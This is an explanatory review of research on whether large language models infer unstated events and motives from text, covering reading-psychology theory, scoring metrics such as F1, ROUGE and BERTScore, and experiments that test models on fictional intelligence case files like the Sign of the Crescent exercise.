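# Can large language models infer implicit events and unstated motives from text?

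## What a text implies and how a model's reading is scored

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. People use such programs to summarise documents and to answer questions about them. Documents, though, leave a good deal out. Writers skip events that any reader will fill in, and they leave causes and motives unnamed, sometimes because the reader will guess them and sometimes because the writer would rather nobody did. Since 2023 researchers have run a fair number of experiments on whether models supply this missing content or mostly hand back the words on the page. The results make little sense without some vocabulary, and a small invented scene can carry most of it:

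> Mara put the umbrella on the shop counter, the price tag still hanging from its handle. The clerk read the receipt, opened the till and counted out three notes. Outside, the sky was clear for the first time in a week.

### Explicit, implicit and absent content

The umbrella on the counter and the notes from the till are explicit content because the text states them. "The shop assistant took out some money" would still count as explicit, since it only replaces words with synonyms.

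The text implies that Mara had bought the umbrella in that shop, that she was bringing it back, and that the clerk gave her a refund. These events are implicit content. The words "buy", "return" and "refund" never appear, but almost any adult reader would infer the events. Mara's motive is probably that the rain has ended and she no longer wants an umbrella, though the text gives less evidence for this.

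Suppose Mara meant the umbrella as a present for her brother. This is absent content because nothing in the three sentences gives a reader grounds to infer it, even if it is true in the world of the story and the author had it in mind.

An item is recoverable if a careful reader could infer it from the text and ordinary knowledge. Explicit items are fairly easy to distinguish from implicit ones, but the difference between implicit and absent items is more a matter of degree, and the motive about the weather falls somewhere between the two.

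Psychologists of reading drew similar distinctions long before large language models existed. Graesser, Millis and Zwaan (1997), in *Discourse Comprehension*, distinguish the exact wording of a text, the basic statements it contains, and the "situation model", the imagined world that a reader builds from those statements and background knowledge. Experimenters separate the three by testing people's memory with an original sentence, a paraphrase, a plausible inference and a false statement. People forget the wording quickly and the situation model very slowly. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) introduces computer scientists to a parallel distinction from the study of narrative, between the fabula, which is the chronological sequence of events, and the discourse, which is the telling of them. Mara's purchase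 is part of the fabula, but the discourse omits it.

Both boundaries matter to anyone who uses a model to read case files, testimony or correspondence. A lawyer with a thousand letters may care most about a payment that the letters imply but never mention, and a summary limited to explicit content will omit it. A model can also make the opposite error and report a payment that the letters give no grounds to infer. Both summaries can be equally fluent, so a lawyer who has not read the letters cannot detect either error from the writing.

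### The inferences that readers make

A reader could in principle draw endless inferences from any sentence, so psychologists study which ones people actually make as they read. *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (Graesser, Singer and Trabasso, 1994) offers one influential answer, a "constructionist" theory. It assumes that readers search after meaning, trying to form an interpretation that serves their own goals, is coherent both from sentence to sentence and as a whole, and explains why the text mentions these actions and events.

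Graesser, Millis and Zwaan illustrate the theory with two lines of a fairy tale, in which a dragon drags off a girl and a hero comes and fights it. The table lists their examples alongside examples for the umbrella scene.

| Kind of inference | Fairy tale | Umbrella scene | Do readers usually make it, on the constructionist theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal or motive | The hero wanted to rescue the girl | Mara wanted her money back | Yes |
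| Earlier cause | The girl was frightened | Mara had bought the umbrella | Yes |
| Means | The hero threw a spear | The clerk checked the date of sale | No |
| Consequence | The hero married the girl | Mara spent the notes on lunch | Mostly no |
| Property | The dragon has scales | The umbrella has metal ribs | No |

Motives and earlier causes differ from other inferences because they answer the question "why?" Readers make few forecasts, since these usually turn out wrong. The few they do make include a character's emotional reaction or an outcome that the context makes almost certain. Some of the evidence comes from a task in which a word like "rescue" appears mid-story and the reader names it aloud. If people name it faster there than in an unrelated context, the idea was probably already in their minds. By this measure, readers infer overall goals much more than means, and causes much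 more than consequences. The full scheme has more classes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Advantages of ChatGPTs and Human Readers in Reasoning*, list thirteen adapted from the 1994 article, including the referents of words, the point of the story and the author's attitude.

The most basic kind of inference connects one sentence to another, and psychologists call it a bridging inference. *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments* (2025) lists working out whom a pronoun refers to and connecting two things the text states separately among its inference types. A bridging inference can also supply an event that the text leaves out. In one classic item, Sharon steps on a piece of glass while swimming near some rocks. If she then calls desperately for help, readers tend to infer that she cut her foot, because otherwise the two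 sentences do not fit together. If she then looks for a lost watch, they infer the cut less often. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports testing two early chatbots on 24 such items. Like people, ChatGPT (version of 9 January 2023) was more likely to make an inference when it was needed to connect the sentences, but Vicuna was not.

The rival "minimalist" view holds that readers infer only what local coherence demands or what comes to mind easily. Experiments reviewed in *Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*, by Noordman, Vonk and colleagues, suggest that what readers infer depends a good deal on what they know and want. In one experiment, people read that chlorine compounds make good propellants for spray cans because they react with almost nothing. The unstated premise is that a propellant must not react with the contents of the can. Readers took about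 as long over the sentence about chlorine compounds whether or not the text had already stated the premise, which suggests that they did not infer it when it was missing. In a follow-up, the text stated the opposite of the premise. Of the people who were only looking for improvements, 76% missed the contradiction, and 45% missed it even after a warning that the text might contain one. But when people knew before reading that they would have to answer "How do spray cans work?", their reading times showed that they made the inference as they read. Experts in economics likewise drew causal inferences from economics texts where non-experts drew none.

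So a fact can be recoverable from a text even if readers don't usually infer it. The umbrella's metal ribs are about as certain as anything in the scene, but nobody thinks of them. The way an experimenter questions a model also matters. Like the question about spray cans, "Why did Mara go to the shop?" shows the model where to look, whereas "Summarise this passage" does not. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second without the results contradicting each other.

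### Abductive inference

None of these conclusions follows by logic. Mara might be buying the umbrella, with the three notes as her change. A refund is a better explanation because the clerk reads a receipt before opening the till, and shops normally issue receipts only after a sale. Reasoning from observations to the explanation that best accounts for them is called abductive inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Tim and Harry, who have ended their friendship after a terrible row. Someone then sees them jogging together, and you conclude that they have made up.

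Unlike deduction, abduction does not guarantee its conclusion even when the premises are true. Induction, in the narrow sense, relies only on frequencies, and you have no statistics on joggers who have quarreled. A new fact can also undo an abductive inference even if every earlier fact still holds. If Tim and Harry are former business partners with money still to settle, their jog is no longer much evidence about their friendship. Similarly, the inference about Mara's refund would be undone if the clerk then said, "and here's your change."

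Abduction picks the best of the explanations that somebody has thought of, and the true one may not be among them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this weakness "the best of a bad lot". A model, like a person, can go wrong by never coming up with the right explanation or by coming up with it and preferring another. Scoring only the final answer does not distinguish these two errors.

### Where answer keys come from

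To score a reading, researchers need an answer key, and there are roughly three ways to get one.

The person who wrote the puzzle or story can supply the reference answer. Writers are the best authority on what happened, since they decided it, but they are less reliable judges of what readers can infer from the text. They cannot easily forget what they know, so a clue that looks obvious to them may not help anyone else.

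Annotators can write down what a text implies. For *GLUCOSE* (2020), Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues had crowd workers do this for short everyday stories and collected about 670,000 statements along ten dimensions covering events, states, motivations and emotions. In a sample entry that *CIS²* (2022) reprints, Fred wakes up late and misses his bus, and the annotation adds that the first event caused or enabled the second. Only the link between the events is implicit, so a model could repeat both sentences accurately without inferring it. Annotators work from the text as readers do, so at least one person was able to infer each item, though another reader might consider the same inference a guess.

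The third way is to ask many readers and keep the answers they agree on. This filters out stray guesses, but presumably also some sharp inferences that few readers would draw. Readers may never agree on some questions. In *NARRABENCH*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) sort questions about stories by how far good answers may differ. A question about a character's name has one right answer. They class motivation and causality as "perspectival", meaning that several answers may be acceptable, depending also on context. They reviewed 78 existing tests, estimated that these cover only about 27% of the narrative tasks in their scheme, and objected that such tests often assume a single right answer. If they are right, a model may score low on motives partly because the answer key includes only one of several good readings.

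Answer keys can also contain information that is absent from the text. The clearest evidence comes from news summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez and colleagues (2020) checked one-sentence summaries, both human-written references and model outputs, for information that a reader could not directly infer from the article. They found it in 73.1% of 500 reference summaries, according to *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021). "Directly" is a strict standard, so a well-informed reader may have been able to infer some of this information, but the share is still surprisingly high for texts that serve as the right answer. People who write summaries or solutions usually know more than the text contains, and they include some of that knowledge.

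A model that leaves out Mara's brother has not misread the text. If a model does name him, it either made a lucky guess or had seen the story before, perhaps in its training data, and it gets credit under the answer key in both cases.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the key for the umbrella scene has five items: Mara had bought the umbrella in that shop; the clerk gave her a refund; she had not used the umbrella; she no longer wanted it because the rain was over; and she had meant it as a present for her brother. A model offers four statements. It correctly infers the purchase and the refund, but it also states that the umbrella was broken and that the clerk was annoyed, neither of which is in the key.

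Precision is the share of the model's statements that are right: 2 out of 4, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the key that the model recovers: 2 out of 5, or 0.40. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / 0.90 ≈ 0.44

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A model that mentioned only the refund would have a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.20. The ordinary average of these is 0.60, but the F1 is 0.33. Because of the absent item, even a perfect reading scores below 1. A reader who recovered all four recoverable items and added nothing would have a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89.

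A model's score depends on which answers count as right. If only those in the key count, "the clerk opened the till" is an error, although it is plainly true. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) had models rebuild the causal diagrams of research papers and gave credit for anything that either the key or the source text supports. This is fairer to the model, but it also lets a model get high precision by restating explicit content. Under such a rule, recall is a better measure of inference, but only for the part of the key that the text leaves unstated.

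### Comparing a model's words with the key

The worked case assumed that statements could be matched to items. With thousands of free-form answers, researchers usually automate this step, and the oldest tools count shared words. ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, counts the words or short runs of words that a candidate shares with a human-written reference. One variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both. METEOR also matches stems, synonyms and listed paraphrases, so "running" can match "run". Counting shared words can miss differences in meaning. In an example from Lin's (2004) slides on ROUGE, the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same score against the reference "police killed the gunman".

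The umbrella scene shows the trouble with implicit content. Take as the reference "Mara took the umbrella back to the shop and the clerk refunded her", which is thirteen words long, and compare two summaries by single words:

- "Mara put the umbrella on the shop counter and the clerk counted out notes" shares eight words with the reference. Its recall is 0.62 and its F1 is 0.59.
- "She returned her purchase and got her money back" shares three. Its recall is 0.23 and its F1 is 0.27.

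The first summary misses the refund but scores more than twice as high as the second, which includes it. Most of the first summary's matches are "the", "and" and the names of things mentioned in the text. Researchers who tried overlap scores on fictional intelligence files found the same problem.

Embedding metrics are meant to compare meanings. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) use a language model to turn each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. To compute recall, the program pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word in the candidate, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and averages the results. It computes precision the same way, starting from the candidate, and combines the two into an F1 score. It can also give rare words more weight. In their example,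 the reference is "people like foreign cars", and METEOR and BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation, both score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Comparing vectors is meant to correct this. They also point out that overlap scores may only mildly penalise a text that swaps cause and effect, such as "B because A" for "A because B", which is a serious flaw if you want to test causes.

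An embedding metric would probably give the second umbrella summary a higher score than a word-overlap metric would, since "refunded" and "money back" should have similar embeddings. But it still averages over words, so the first summary keeps its many near-perfect matches, and it doesn't test whether the refund took place. Maynez and colleagues found that both ROUGE and BERTScore track human judgements of faithfulness less well than entailment measures do. Those measures estimate how far the source text implies the summary.

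A model judge is a second language model that grades the first one's answer against a key or rubric. Saklad and colleagues had DeepSeek v3.2 judge whether each item in a model's causal diagram appears in the key or the text, how close the meaning is, and whether the item is broader or narrower than its counterpart. For recall, the judge also rated how central each item in the key is, so that missing a main cause lowers the score more than missing a side issue. They scored precision and recall in separate prompts because combining them made the grading less accurate. They also compared four candidate judges, whose scores correlated at between 0.78 and 0.91, and found no sign that the DeepSeek judge favoured another DeepSeek model.

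That is decent evidence that the ranking of models does not depend much on the choice of judge, but weaker evidence that the grades are correct, because four language models may well make the same mistakes. For example, if a summary says "the clerk counted out notes" and the key item is "the clerk gave Mara a refund", a judge may infer the refund itself and credit the summary with it. The rubric has to make the judge check whether the summary names the event, or the score will partly measure the judge's own inferences.

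## Fictional intelligence files: language models against the written solution

Trainee intelligence analysts practise on invented case files. Each file is a stack of short reports about people, payments, journeys and phone calls, and no single report contains the plot that connects them. The designer also writes out the solution. These files are well suited to experiments because the answer key already exists and most of what matters in it is deliberately left implicit in the reports.

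In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) gave three such exercises to language models. They concluded that the models summarise the reports well but miss the story behind them, and that this limit is "rather inherent to the LLMs in general". The first conclusion is reasonably well supported for the models they tested, but the second is much weaker. The evidence for the first comes from a close reading of the output rather than from the tables of scores.

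### The three exercises

| Exercise | Reports | Relevant | Irrelevant | Form of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the Crescent | 41 | 25 | 16 | 3 subplots in 8 charts |
| Atlantic Storm | 111 | 65 | 46 | 6 subplots in 13 charts |
| Manpad | 50 | 21 | 29 | Rule-based grading scheme |

Sign of the Crescent (Crescent) comes from a 2003 book on intelligence analysis by Hughes and Schum, which Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2025) cite in *Agentic Reasoning and Refinement through Semantic Interaction*. In its plot, one man, Muhammed bin Harazi, funds and coordinates three attacks planned for the same time, involving a container ship bound for Boston, a train to Atlanta and the New York Stock Exchange. In Atlantic Storm, a group is smuggling dangerous material into the United States through the Caribbean.

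The irrelevant reports look much like the relevant ones. In one sample report, a Pentagon expert on the Middle East leaves home one evening for a hardware shop and disappears, and the FBI suspects an abduction. A reader can't tell from this report alone whether the disappearance is connected to the plot.

*Interactive and Iterative Discovery of Entity Network Subgraphs* (2016), which predates large language models, shows how the relevant reports fit together. Two men enrolled at the University of Virginia hold expired student visas and have attended no classes for two semesters. They and a third man, who has had explosives training, reserve one-way first-class tickets on Amtrak's Train 19 to Atlanta. A businessman, Abdul Ramazi, has sent money to one of the students and to the manager of a New Jersey carpet shop. After a fire at the shop, explosives turn up in the basement. No report mentions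 an attack on a train, but an analyst who sees all these facts together can infer one. The inference is abductive, since expired visas, one-way tickets and a payment to a carpet seller could each have an innocent explanation.

People find such files hard too. In *Dropping the Baton?* (2019), Li, Manns and colleagues gave crowd workers a mystery adapted from a real training exercise for analysts, with some names and places changed. Three of the plotters use aliases and forged papers, phone messages contain code words, and the calls and the names of the phones' owners are recorded in separate documents. In *Steering LLM Summarization with Visual Workspaces for Sensemaking* (2024), Tang, Krokos and colleagues report that eight people in a user study averaged 19 points out of 33 on Crescent itself, with scores from 11 to 29.

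### Removing the explicit facts from the key

The solution charts for Crescent and Atlantic Storm mix explicit facts with conclusions, so a model could have scored well against the full charts by copying out the reports. Yousuf and colleagues therefore went through the charts by hand and deleted every item that came straight from a document, leaving only implicit content. For Manpad they worked from the grading scheme instead, so a model may still earn points there by restating what it read.

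The items in the Crescent key that Yousuf and colleagues print vary in how far they go beyond the text. The reports mention explosives missing from a company, and the key lists them as stolen, which is hardly an inference. It takes more to conclude that Ramazi's payment to the carpet seller was for explosives, or that a message about being in the office at nine on 30 April gives the hour of the attacks. The key also includes how the three passengers will divide their load among their luggage and what they intend to do with their sleeping compartment. A reader might guess something like this from tickets and bank records, but it's hard to see how anyone could be confident of it.

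Some of the answer key may therefore be impossible to infer from the text. Yousuf and colleagues did not ask human readers to solve the exercises, so nobody knows which items can be inferred or what score a capable analyst would get. The average of 19 out of 33 comes from a different scoring scheme, based on who, what, when and where, but it suggests that many readers cannot infer a fair part of the Crescent solution.

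### How the dynamic evidence tree works

In the simplest condition, the experimenters put the reports into the prompt and asked for the story. When an exercise's reports did not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, they used a random sample. They tried many prompts that asked for implicit connections and the broader story, but the models mostly returned summaries.

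Yousuf and colleagues put part of the blame on memory. An analyst keeps several lines of investigation open for weeks and adds to them as reports arrive, whereas a single prompt has no place to keep them. They built one, the dynamic evidence tree, which is a collection of linked notes. An evidential note holds the content of one report. A hypothesis note holds a short account that a model has written from several other notes. The program takes the reports in date order and treats each one as follows:

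1. A language model condenses the report into a concise statement. It can split a report into several statements if necessary, but each report in these exercises produced only one.
2. An embedding model turns the statement into a vector, and the program retrieves the stored notes whose vectors are most similar.
3. A language model reads the retrieved notes and discards those that have nothing to do with the new statement.
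4. If any notes remain, the program looks up the hypotheses they already belong to and collects all the evidence beneath them. A language model then writes a short narrative from this evidence and the new statement, and the program stores it as a new hypothesis note above them.
5. The program runs the same search on the new hypothesis, so that two separate lines of investigation can merge.

A report with no related notes stays on its own until something later connects to it. After the last report, the program uses the largest tree as the input for the final account. In a variant, each note gathers everything known about one person, and the links connect people.

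Suppose one report states that a ship is due in Boston and another that two men have rented a storage unit in the Netherlands. If the ship is carrying what the men stored, the two reports belong together, but they share few words and neither refers to the other. A search by similarity could easily miss the pair, and the filter in the third step cannot help, because it only removes notes that the search has found. The program therefore needs some sign of the connection in the wording of the reports before it can prompt a model to infer it. Yousuf and colleagues measured the distances between report vectors in Crescent and Atlantic Storm and found that the spread within each group, relevant or irrelevant, was almost the same as the distance between the two groups.

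The trees also contained few hypotheses. The 41 Crescent reports led to four hypothesis notes, and the 111 Atlantic Storm reports to 17.

### Finding the relevant reports

Yousuf and colleagues first tested whether the system could separate relevant reports from noise. For comparison, they clustered the reports by their vectors with several algorithms and kept the best result for each exercise. The table gives F1 scores.

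| Method | Crescent | Atlantic Storm | Manpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Evidence tree without condensing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Full system | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Calling every report relevant | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The last row is not in their paper, but it follows from the number of reports in each exercise. A program that calls all 41 Crescent reports relevant has a recall of 1 and a precision of 25/41, which gives an F1 of 0.76. This assumes that F1 refers to the relevant reports, as it usually does. Clustering does worse than this program on all three exercises, so it is a weak baseline. The full system's F1 is only 0.04 to 0.06 higher than that of a program that calls every report relevant. Yousuf and colleagues describe the improvement over clustering as marginal and conclude that their retrieval is not good enough, even with two steps.

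Missed reports matter for the inference test because the model that writes the final account can't use clues from a report it never receives. If it fails to infer the plot because those clues are missing, the failure is one of retrieval rather than inference.

### Scores for the narratives

The next table compares GPT-3.5's accounts with the keys. The first number in each cell is METEOR and the second is ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words.

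| Method | Crescent | Atlantic Storm | Manpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.27 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.33 / 0.27 |
| Plain prompt, reports chosen by clustering | 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.35 / 0.35 |
| Evidence tree without condensing | 0.25 / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Full evidence tree | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| Tree with one note per person | 0.27 / 0.29 | 0.17 / 0.27 | 0.19 / 0.24 |

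The full tree helped most on Atlantic Storm, where METEOR rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Atlantic Storm is by far the largest exercise, so the tree may have helped by letting the model use reports that a random sample left out. On Manpad, the tree lowered METEOR from 0.33 to 0.27 but raised ROUGE-1 from 0.27 to 0.36. Condensing the reports seems to matter a good deal, since scores mostly fell without it.

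Yousuf and colleagues tried to make the models more imaginative by telling them to be creative and by varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. These attempts achieved little, and with plain prompts neither produced a trend.

They also had GPT-4 rate the accounts from 1 to 7 for relevance, coverage and thoughtfulness. They read the ratings as confirming the word-overlap scores, which is generous because the ratings were mixed. The full system got higher ratings than the plain prompts on Atlantic Storm. On Crescent it received 5, 3 and 5, while the plain prompt with clustered reports received 5, 4 and 5. On Manpad it received 1, 1 and 4, while a plain prompt with a random sample of reports received 3, 2.5 and 5.

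The comparison between models surprised Yousuf and colleagues more. GPT-4's METEOR scores were 0.25, 0.23 and 0.28 on the three exercises, slightly lower than those of GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt. Mistral-7B, a much smaller open model, scored 0.26, 0.25 and 0.34. Llama 2 mostly scored a little lower, and Gemma 2 came last despite being the newest of the five. Neither size nor model family seemed to make much difference, so they inferred that the limitation lies in language models themselves.

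### The solution to the wrong exercise

Yousuf and colleagues also compared the written solutions with one another, and the results are the best reason to distrust these scores. Crescent and Atlantic Storm have different plots and characters, yet their solutions have a BERTScore of 0.80, a METEOR of 0.22 and a ROUGE-1 of 0.23 when compared with each other. GPT-3.5, given the Crescent reports and a plain prompt, got a ROUGE-1 of 0.22 against the Crescent solution, slightly lower than the Atlantic Storm solution's score.

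BERTScore, which is meant to compare meanings, is even less useful here. A random text scores between 0.77 and 0.79 against the three solutions. A model's account of Atlantic Storm scores 0.81 against the correct solution, 0.80 against Crescent's and 0.81 against Manpad's. The account therefore scores about 0.04 higher than random text, and about the same against the wrong solutions as against the right one. METEOR gives the same account 0.21 against the right solution and 0.20 against Crescent's. ROUGE-1 does separate these two, at 0.34 and 0.23.

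This is probably because all the files belong to one genre. They report aliases, bank accounts, border crossings and dates in much the same way, so any competent paragraph about one plot shares a lot of language with a paragraph about another. The sentence that names the hidden cargo or the target is a small part of a long solution, so a model that got it right would raise its score very little.

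This weakens the pessimistic reading of the tables as much as the optimistic one. If METEOR barely distinguishes one exercise from another, a rise of 0.09 on Atlantic Storm is poor evidence that the tree helped a model infer more. The flat scores across five models are equally poor evidence that GPT-4 infers no more than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 might have recovered twice as many hidden events without much change in its scores. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend using large models as judges instead, but their argument for an inherent limit still rests largely on the metrics they reject.

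### The Holland Queen

What remains is their reading of the accounts, and here they have a good example. One of the three Crescent subplots concerns a container ship, the Holland Queen. The reports never state that anything is wrong with its cargo. The account that the evidence-tree system produced includes these facts:

- The Holland Queen is bound for Boston and should arrive on 29 April.
- A man in Amsterdam, Hans Pakes, works on the ship.
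- A man in New York with links to the Taliban has been making calls to Pakes.
- Two men arrested in the Netherlands had traces of hazardous material in their truck.
- Two other men rented a storage unit that contained similar traces.

A reader who knows that the file hides a plot will probably suspect that the ship is carrying the material. According to the key, the suspicion is correct, the two men with the storage unit loaded the containers, and a member of the group is on board. The system's account gives the ship's destination and arrival date and then turns to Pakes's background. Yousuf and colleagues report that different versions of their system described the people and things in the documents but never inferred that the cargo might be dangerous.

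The example is strong because it rules out several other explanations for the model's failure. Retrieval and condensing did not lose the relevant facts, which all appear in the final account, some of them a few sentences apart. The inference is also modest and requires no outside knowledge. The model only had to recognize that somebody might have put something dangerous in the containers, not work out who loaded them.

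Similarly, the same account states in one sentence that the carpet seller, Hani al Hallak, deposited cheques from Ramazi's bank account and had explosives in his shop. It doesn't include the key's explanation that Ramazi was paying for the explosives. It does include packages sent to officials in Seattle, although Seattle has no part in any of the three attacks. On this evidence, the system lists both relevant and irrelevant clues and leaves readers to draw the conclusion.

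Still, this is one reading of a few accounts, made by the people who built the system. They mark which statements in the key the model matched and which it missed, but they give no count and don't mention an independent reader. The instructions may also have affected what the models wrote. The tree has a model write short narratives repeatedly, in some runs with a limit of 100 or 150 words for each hypothesis, and a model that follows such an instruction may reasonably spend its words on what the reports state. The prompts did ask for hidden connections in general terms, but a direct question ("What might the Holland Queen be carrying?") would have separated a model that cannot draw the inference from one that doesn't state it unprompted. The question can change which inferences get made, as with the readers who were told in advance to explain how spray cans work.

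A small experiment in the same paper suggests that the ability was there in some form. Yousuf and colleagues gave a model brief descriptions of two people and asked how they might be connected. The model speculated that they were linked because their names were similar. That guess is useful in Crescent, where the key identifies "Abdulla Ramzi" as another alias of the man who calls himself Abdul Ramazi. When the experimenters added two more people, the model no longer made the guess. The position of the descriptions in the prompt also mattered. The failure looks more like a problem of scale or attention than an inability to go beyond the text.

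### Train 19 and outside knowledge

A few links in Crescent depend on facts that are in none of the reports. The three men with the one-way tickets are to travel on Amtrak's Train 19, and the word "Crescent" comes up separately in later reports. A reader must know that Train 19 is called the Crescent to connect the two.

It isn't obvious whether this counts as recoverable. The name is ordinary knowledge to someone who often takes the train through Virginia, but trivia to most other readers. Yousuf and colleagues think that a language model would probably need a search engine or a timetable to find the name, and they recommend giving models access to such sources. Their guess may be too pessimistic, since the train's name and number are on Amtrak's website and language models are trained on a great deal of such text. Asking each model for the name of Train 19 would have settled this in a minute.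 If a model gives the right name when asked but misses the link in the file, the problem is a failure to use information it already has, which a search engine would not fix.

### Whether the limit is inherent

Yousuf and colleagues call the limitation inherent, but they add that preliminary tests of OpenAI's o1, which was not available when they submitted the paper, showed substantial improvement. They credit the reasoning steps that o1 works through before it answers. They give no scores or examples, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But o1 is also a language model, so if it did substantially better, the limitation came from the models of 2023 and 2024, or from how people were using them, and is not inherent to language models.

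*Can an LLM Induce a Graph?* (Yousuf, Khatri and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by members of the same group, complicates this. It turned the Crescent and Atlantic Storm files into a test of finding hidden links between people. Each person had a short profile, and two annotators identified by hand which people were connected through shared activities or affiliations. The researchers then mixed the profiles of connected and unconnected people, varied the distance between the connected profiles, and asked models to name the connected pairs.

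GPT-4o named few false pairs but missed many true ones, even in short prompts. To capture both kinds of error, the experimenters defined a score that they call memory drift:

drift = 1 − max(0, (2 × TP − 0.5 × FP − FN) / (2 × P))

Here TP is the number of true links the model finds, FP the number of false links it adds, FN the number of true links it misses, and P the total number of true links. A drift of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The formula penalizes omissions heavily. If there are four true links and a model finds two of them and adds no false ones, it has perfect precision and a recall of one half, but its drift is 1 − (4 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

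For GPT-4o, drift rose sharply once prompts passed about 2,000 tokens, or perhaps 1,500 English words. o1 did about as well as GPT-4o on short prompts and worse on longer ones, with lower recall. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step also lowered its scores. These results count against the idea that extra reasoning solves the problem, and 1,500 words is short compared with the exercises, the smallest of which has 41 reports. But the 2025 test only qualifies the remark about o1 and doesn't refute it, because naming pairs is a different task from explaining a plot. A model could miss several minor acquaintances and still work out what the ship is carrying, or link every member of the group correctly and fail to infer what they intend.

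The most direct challenge to the 2024 conclusion comes from a much smaller experiment. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, gave GPT-4 ten documents about a fictional plot and scored each of its hypotheses against a key. The plot is very likely a version of part of Crescent with the names changed. In both, someone in North Bergen, New Jersey, deposits cheques from another suspect's account. When GPT-4 could choose its own approach, it covered 10 of the 15 hypotheses in the key, six of them in full. Crowd workers in the 2019 study had covered four. The crowd did better on supporting facts, covering 17, all in full, while GPT-4 covered six, none in full. The key includes the account and bank the cheques came from, but one of the machine-or-crowd analyses describes the two people only as having "financial ties".

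GPT-4, which supposedly restates facts and misses hypotheses, did nearly the opposite here. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, since each would make an inference easier to draw or detect. This experiment used ten documents instead of 41, and they may have included no wholly irrelevant reports, since the 2019 version had ten relevant documents and five misleading ones. GPT-4 also had explicit instructions to propose several plausible hypotheses, and the experimenters looked for each hypothesis separately instead of counting shared words.

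Li and colleagues measured how much of the key GPT-4 covered but not how many of its other hypotheses were wrong, so it may have had high recall and low precision. The human baseline is also weak, because the crowd workers handled the material in small pieces that they passed from one group to the next, and they were asked to find the target of the attack, not to reconstruct the whole plot. GPT-4's score of 10 out of 15 shows that it could infer a good part of a hidden plot from a small file, but not whether it would also have filled the gaps with invented plots.

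In the workspace experiments by Tang and colleagues, GPT-4o without help from a workspace averaged about a third of the points on the full Crescent file when scored on the content of its answers, well below the human average of 19 out of 33. This result supports the 2024 finding better than any of the word-overlap scores do. Together with the ten-document result, it suggests that the models of 2023 and 2024 could infer hidden events from a small, fairly clean set of documents but often failed to do so from a large, noisy one.

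Nobody appears to have repeated the written-solution test with a model released in 2025 or 2026. Tang and colleagues (2025) used the 41 Crescent reports with GPT-4o mini, but they tested how well a model revises a report after a user highlights or rearranges documents. In the abstract of his 2026 dissertation, *Improving LLM Reasoning and Retrieval for Structured and Complex Information Spaces*, Yousuf still describes "gaps between summarization and true inference" when discussing the work on multiple documents, but he is summarizing the earlier findings, not testing newer models.

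A rerun would now also have to account for contamination. The Crescent exercise has circulated since 2003, and the 2024 paper prints part of its solution, so the answer may be in a recent model's training data. The model could then name the cargo of the Holland Queen without inferring anything from the reports. Changing the names, as the 2019 study did, would help, but a model might still recognise the exercise from the three one-way train tickets, the carpet shop and the ship due in Boston.

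## Adding structure: workspaces, fixed steps and guiding questions

A model that misses a hidden plot in a large, noisy file might do better if someone first removed the irrelevant reports, sorted the rest into groups, or told it which steps to follow. Researchers have tried several such aids, and in one experiment the score rose from about a third of the available points to more than four fifths. But sorting the evidence is a large part of the inference. Someone who groups a storage unit in the Netherlands with a ship bound for Boston, for example, has already worked out much of the plot.

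### A workspace for the Crescent files

Analysts often spread documents over a table, group related ones, underline names and add notes. Tang and colleagues did the same on an online whiteboard for the Crescent exercise and tested whether the result helped GPT-4o write a better report. Their copy of the exercise has 40 reports, 23 of them relevant. They grouped the relevant reports into named clusters, highlighted the names of the key participants, attached notes about the coordinator and drew lines to show the reports' chronological order. They converted this work into structured text and added it to the prompt piece by piece to see what each piece contributed.

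The sample prompt casts GPT-4o as an FBI agent who has to predict a terrorist threat, including when and where it will happen, so the model didn't have to infer that somebody was planning an attack. GPT-4o wrote ten reports in each condition, each at a different temperature. The rubric has 33 points:

- 12 for who: three people in each of the three subplots, plus 3 points for the coordinator
- 6 for where: the three targets
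- 5 for when: the date and the time
- 5 for recognising a coordinated attack
- 5 for the explosives used in each subplot and for not naming any wrong locations

The table gives average scores in percent. The "what" column seems to combine the last two items, since the totals add up only if it does.

| Material in the prompt | Total | Who | When | Where | What |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 34.4 | 20 | 27 | 33 | 56 |
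| All reports, with highlights | 46.4 | 51 | 27 | 27 | 62 |
| All reports, with notes | 48.8 | 35 | 92 | 32 | 54 |
| All reports, with connecting lines | 44.4 | 28 | 69 | 28 | 61 |
| Relevant reports only | 45.5 | 38 | 19 | 47 | 67 |
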